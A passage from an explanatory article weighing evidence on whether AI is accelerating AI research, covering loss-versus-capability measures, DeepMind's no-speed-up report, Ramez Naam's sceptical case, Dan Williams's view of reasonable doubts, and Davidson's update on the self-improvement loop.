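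Loss also doesn't measure what changes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the same limitation when he published his company's curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

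If OpenAI's base models had improved so suddenly, broad tests of ability should have shown it, but they did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output when working on a problem. That could explain why the loss breaks its trend while two capability indices do not. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing. If the two indices were still on their old trend by then, it would be hard to call the fall in loss an intelligence explosion.

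### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October that it could find no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

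In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His statement and the October report can both be true. The October figures may predate the latest models. Or AI may already have been doing a good deal in October while research became harder at about the same rate, in which case the index would rise steadily but would have slowed without AI's help. Recursive self-improvement can therefore matter a great deal to the company without accelerating progress. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence that the trend has changed, because it doesn't describe a measurement, as the October report does.

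DeepMind's result is also evidence that handing programming to AI does not always double a company's pace. Either Anthropic used AI better, measured progress differently, or some of its acceleration had another cause.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the science fiction writer and futurist Ramez Naam made the fullest sceptical case of the autumn, a few weeks before most of these figures came out. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself and expected it to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies, but he doubted that the help would sustain itself. He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to keep going, let alone run away.

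His reasons are mostly about diminishing returns. Large gains on benchmarks lead to much smaller gains in practice, because real research is harder than the tests. Developers need exponentially more resources to keep the same pace, and better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data he had.

The third of these points has held up worst, since METR's figures from inside Anthropic and OpenAI's loss curve both appeared within about two months. They show a change of pace, though not runaway growth, and Naam had no access to the unreleased models that make the change visible. The argument from resources has a different weakness. On an index like Epoch's, steady progress takes exponentially growing inputs by construction. The same curve would appear whether the loop was weak or strong, so its shape alone is little evidence of diminishing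 returns.

Any single estimate of the loop's strength also averages over older models that gave researchers little help, which lowers the estimate. Under the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, a loop five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, would mean that a 16-point rise in the index had made researchers only about 1.25 to 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain for the same rise, which would make the loop about 1.6 times too weak. The engineers may well have exaggerated, but they would have to be wrong by a lot for Naam's figure to be right.

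If Tadepalli is right about research compute, Naam's conclusion could still hold despite the newer data. Part of the speed-up would have come from a larger budget, and the loop through software alone would be weaker than it appears from METR's figures. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same, and he asked for better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, did not take a side. He suspected that the dispute mattered less in practice than people thought, because AI would be strongly superhuman before long with or without an explosion.

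### Which doubts remain reasonable

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) tried to work out which doubts still make sense. He divided the view he was examining into three forecasts, each combining a direction with a speed: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon after arriving.

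Williams thought that a responsible sceptic can no longer dismiss language models as elaborate autocomplete, deny that they can do things they plainly do, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall. Such predictions have a poor record. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025.

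Williams thinks the reasonable doubts are about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and the effects on society may be more gradual. One general reason for these doubts is that forecasts of the largest and fastest change in history have usually been wrong, a point close to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence. Williams sympathises with the sceptics but finds none of their arguments conclusive, so he wants collective decisions to allow for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong.

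The measurements fit Naam's division well. METR's report makes it difficult to deny that AI contributes to AI research, and Naam never denied it. Nothing published so far shows the pace of that research rising for a second time.

### How researchers changed their minds

Many people who study the question were surprised by how fast Anthropic was moving. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had long been warning of this. Cotra considered the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

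In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who has worked on models of the software loop for years, drew more careful conclusions from the report. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, because it was already better at the work, and improving faster, than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He explained the difference by examining each step of the loop in turn.

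- Better AI supplies more research labour. He now thought this link much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the index had brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour produces more research, even without more compute. He thought this link somewhat stronger. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running out of compute for experiments, which contradicts the strictest views of that bottleneck, but the shortage could still begin to bite later.
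- More research produces better AI. Here he changed his mind only a little, since some of the recent progress had come from reinforcement learning being an unusually productive idea.

Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about the second link. Davidson assumed that labour had accelerated and compute had not. If Anthropic expanded its research compute at the same time, the doubling does not show that more labour is enough without more compute, and the stricter views of the compute bottleneck could still be right. Anthropic could settle this point by publishing how much compute it used for experiments in each quarter since 2024.

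Davidson thought the larger question "still could go either way". He added that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never became self-sustaining, and that people were not ready for that.
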